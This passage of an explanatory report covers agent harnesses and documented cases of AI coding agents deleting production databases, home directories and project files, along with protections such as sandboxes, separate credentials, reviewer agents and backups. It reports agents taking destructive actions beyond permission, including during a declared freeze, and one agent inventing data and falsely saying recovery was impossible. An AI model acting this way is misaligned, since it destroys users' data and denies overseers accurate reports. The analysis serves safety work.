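*StateHarness* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a harness that helps agents keep track of what their changes affect. The agent keeps files outside the conversation where it records its current problem and theory, its decisions and test results, links between parts of the code, and procedures that have repeatedly failed. As the agent works, the harness gives it a short summary of these files. When the agent is about to change how other code calls a function, the harness searches for callers, tests and documentation that may also need changes. If the agent seems stuck, for instance if it keeps rereading the same file, a separate model session searches the records for something the agent has overlooked.

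Zou and colleagues compared this harness with ordinary Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 5 in both:

| Test | Claude Code | StateHarness |
|---|---|---|
| Series of code reorganisations completed | 29.4% | 35.3% |
| Checks that related code and documentation were updated | 87.0% | 95.4% |
| Average score on five long command-line tasks | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Bugs fixed in series of related bugs | 35.1% | 39.5% |
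| Working tests broken while fixing those bugs | 16 | 23 |

The clearest gain is in updating related code and documentation, which is what the records are for. The evidence that agents finish more work is weaker, because the rates in the first row match 5 and 6 completed series out of 17. Agents fixed more bugs but also broke more working tests, so the harness didn't solve the problem of regressions. It also used 29% to 42% more tokens in the two evaluations with published usage figures, which leave out some of the separate sessions.

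The runs in those two tests lasted only about five to nine minutes on average, so they provide little evidence about whether such records would help an agent that works all night and has far more to forget. Zou and colleagues also tested only the complete system, so it is unclear which part produced the gains.

In one bug-fixing run, the harness instructed the agent to rerun the tests for every file it changed. The agent found that its fix had broken a test that used to pass, so it replaced the fix with a narrower one. Plain Claude Code stopped once the tests for the bug passed, leaving ten regressions. In a different task, the agent recorded that its data-compression program had missed its targets, noted that the program might need more adjustment, and stopped. Its records were accurate, but nothing in the harness forced it to act on them.

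## Data destroyed by coding agents

If an agent deletes the only copy of a company's customer records, the loss is permanent. Faulty code, by contrast, can be repaired, and so can much of the damage agents do to their own runs. Bun's agents discarded each other's edits, and one of Carlini's agents killed its own restart loop, but they could do the work again.

A mistake by the model can permanently destroy data only if the agent has permission to delete the data and no usable backup exists.

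### Replit: a freeze that froze nothing

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application on Replit, a service that hosts programs and provides an AI agent to write them. The application displayed a database of business contacts. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission. The agent also had instructions to show every proposed change before making it, and Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze".

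Fortune (2025) reports that on the ninth day, Lemkin found that the agent had deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When he questioned it, the agent wrote that it had run unauthorised commands and had "panicked". The claim of panic is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible motive for almost anything in its history.

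The agent had also invented reports and user data. It told Lemkin that recovery was impossible, and he seems to have believed it. The Stack notes that Replit's documentation described a rollback that reverses database changes as well as code. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, Replit recovered the data, so the lasting damage was much smaller than it first appeared.

The freeze evidently did not remove the agent's access to the live database, so it protected the data only as long as the agent obeyed it. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* reports that Replit's chief executive apologised and that the company then separated databases and made rollbacks safer. Separation is the stronger remedy because an agent working on the development copy can make the same mistake without touching real records.

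### PocketOS: backups on the same volume

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted PocketOS's production database and the attached backups with a single request to the hosting company Railway, according to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* by PocketOS founder Crane.

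The agent was working in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found that a login credential didn't match. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reports that the agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, which contained the production data, instead of asking for help. The whole sequence took about nine seconds. PocketOS had created the agent's access key for managing domain names, but the key worked for every operation, in production as well as staging.

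Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups, according to Botcrawl, but few customers would expect backups to be deleted along with the original data. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still had no clear answer about recovery, and PocketOS was running on an old copy with large gaps. Railway eventually restored the data. Particle News attributes this to disaster backups that Railway kept elsewhere. Railway also began applying its 48-hour delay before deletions become final to requests like the agent's, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

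### GPT-5.6 and the home directory

Within days of GPT-5.6's release in July 2026, several developers reported that it had deleted their files while running in OpenAI's Codex. The investor Matt Shumer lost most of the files in his Mac's home directory, which holds a user's personal files. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* describes how a second agent, assigned to review the work during a clean-up task, misread the setting that identifies this folder and ran a command to delete it. Shumer noticed and stopped the process partway, but in an overnight run it would have continued to the end.

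Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, explained the deletions on 16 July in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026). He mentioned "a handful of reports" but gave no number. He said the deletions most commonly happened when users had given Codex full access to the computer, with no sandbox and no automatic review of risky actions. The model tried to change the home-directory setting, HOME, to point to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home directory by mistake.

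Sottiaux didn't publish the commands, so this example is hypothetical. An agent changes HOME in one command session and later runs a command in another session to delete everything in HOME. The change applied only to the first session, so the second command deletes the user's own files.

A mix-up over the home directory could explain Shumer's loss, but it doesn't obviously explain that of Bruno Lemos, a developer who reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted an entire production database. According to *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026), the model had run "destructive integration tests" without being asked to. Vaughan found that every reported deletion had happened with full access, outside the sandbox.

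An earlier model in Codex also caused such a loss before GPT-5.6. In the forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a student reports that the model deleted 700 GB from across the hard drive after being told to remove unnecessary files from a project.

OpenAI had documented a related tendency before the reports. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* notes that, according to the system card, the model may look for a way around an obstacle and take destructive action instead of asking the user. Instructions to be especially persistent make this worse. Overnight harnesses, including Carlini's, often contain such instructions to keep agents from stopping too early.

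OpenAI said the deletions should not happen even with full access, and began steering users towards safer settings. In August it also changed the software, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026). Codex now checks the target of a deletion command before running it, and users can no longer switch on full access by accident. The second change suggests some users had not knowingly accepted the risk.

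### Clean-up scripts that deleted the wrong files

Agents working on long projects create many temporary folders and test copies that have to be deleted afterwards. Two developers lost real work in this kind of cleanup soon after the Codex reports.

In August Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude Fable for a script that would give each agent its own temporary folder and delete it when the agent finished. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, Fable proposed extra code to avoid deleting files still in use, but Guillemot found the result too complicated. Fable then started an adversarial review of the script. Anthropic's safety system classified the work as risky and switched the session to older models. One of them, Opus 4.8, deleted Guillemot's 700 GB data folder and a week's work while testing the safeguards. It is unclear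 whether Fable would have avoided the mistake. Testing on dummy files in an isolated container would have made the mistake harmless with either model.

In September another developer reported that a clean-up script written by Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a Windows project in 103 seconds. According to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, the agent had instructions to modify only a test copy, but the script failed to recognise folder links that led from the copy to the real project. At that speed, even someone watching would have had little time to react. The deletion also damaged the project's local Git history, which many developers rely on to undo an agent's changes.

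A similar mistake in November did much less lasting harm. When asked to renumber pages, Claude deleted University of Chicago law professor William Baude's syllabus and a year of his lecture notes. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that Baude recovered the files from Dropbox, which kept earlier versions where Claude couldn't reach them.

| Case | Model's error | Permission that allowed the damage | Backup |
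|---|---|---|---|
| Lemkin, July 2025 | Ran destructive commands during a freeze | Write access to the live database | Available, but the agent reported that recovery was impossible |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Deleted a storage volume to fix a login problem | A key valid for every operation | Deleted with the volume; the host later restored the data |
| Shumer, July 2026 | Deleted the real home directory | Full access without a sandbox | None mentioned in the reports |
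| Guillemot, August 2026 | Deleted real files while testing a script | Access to the real data folder during the test | None mentioned in the reports |
| Windows project, September 2026 | Wrote a script that followed links out of the test copy | Access to the original project | Local Git history damaged as well |
| Baude, November 2026 | Deleted files while renumbering pages | Access to the original documents | Dropbox's version history |

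### Why the reports give no rate

Sottiaux called the deletions extremely rare, but OpenAI has not said how many runs the handful of reports came from. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the security company Cyera counted 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Nobody counts the runs without damage, so the rate is unknown. It would be 1 in 10,000 if there had been 1.88 million runs, and 1 in a million if there had been 188 million.

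The number of cases is uncertain too. People who restore their files from a backup may never report the loss, while a striking story from a well-known investor spreads quickly. Some reports are unconfirmed, such as lasertiger's *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd*, which describes more than $10,000 of damage by the newer GPT-6 Sol. The cases therefore can't show whether one company's agents are more dangerous than another's, or whether the problem is growing. OpenAI's own simulations are somewhat better evidence, because they compared models under similar conditions. In them, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously objectionable actions, a category that includes deleting data, more often than GPT-5.5.

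Even a very low rate of data loss could matter to a company that runs many agents. Suppose one overnight run in 10,000 destroys something valuable. A developer who starts 250 runs a year would have about a 2.5% chance of a loss in that year. A company with 100 runs a night could expect an average of one loss every 100 nights.

### What protection costs overnight

A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system enforces on what an agent's commands can access. In Codex's default mode, the agent can edit files and run commands in the project folder, but it needs approval to change files elsewhere or use the network. These limits would have stopped a command to delete the home directory. They also stop an unattended agent from downloading a missing library, because no one is there to approve it. OpenAI can also run Codex in the cloud, in an isolated container with no access to the user's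 computer. A sandbox doesn't protect the files inside the project folder, because the agent has to be able to edit them.

Separate credentials protect data outside the project. If an agent has only the password for a test database, it can't delete the production one, however badly it misunderstands its task. The developer has to set up the test database with realistic records, and faults that appear only with real data may go unnoticed until the morning. The agent also can't release the finished program by itself. As the PocketOS case shows, the separation has to cover every key the agent can find.

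Requiring a person's approval for risky actions is the hardest protection to combine with unattended work. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, of which 720, or about one in 14, went beyond the sandbox and would have needed approval. If such requests came at random, a run of 100 actions would have less than a 0.1% chance of needing no approval, so an agent started in the evening would probably spend most of the night waiting.

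Users try to avoid these interruptions, sometimes in ways that remove the protection they provide. Some switch to full access. Trębacz and colleagues also found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's users had approved in advance every command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything, including deleting files.

Their alternative is to have a second agent review each request. It approved 713 of the 720 requests in the sample. After four of the seven rejections, the working agent found a safer way to continue, and the other three stopped the run to ask a person. At that rate, a run of 1,000 actions would still have about a 26% chance of stopping at least once. A harness could further reduce the time lost by letting the agent work on something else while a request waits.

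The reviewer also misses some actions it should block. In artificial tests of overeager behaviour, including irreversible operations, it blocked 90.3% of them. That is far better than having no review, but missing about one in ten is a poor record if the action would delete the only copy of a database. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer does not guarantee security, and it does not check what an agent does inside the sandbox.

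Backups let an agent keep working without approval because they make more of its mistakes reversible. A snapshot, a saved copy of the data at one moment, takes storage space and has to be kept where the agent can't delete it. It also lacks any later changes. If an agent corrupts an online shop's database at 3 a.m. and the owner restores the midnight snapshot at 8 a.m., the shop loses eight hours of customers' orders. Backups can also be incomplete. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that when Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one in July, the backups restored only part of the data.

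Delayed deletion, which Railway extended after the PocketOS incident, suits overnight work well because the agent can carry on as if the data were gone, and a person can still cancel the deletion the next day. But a 48-hour delay doesn't cover a whole weekend. If an agent deletes a database at 6 p.m. on Friday, the deletion becomes final at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before anyone returns to the office.
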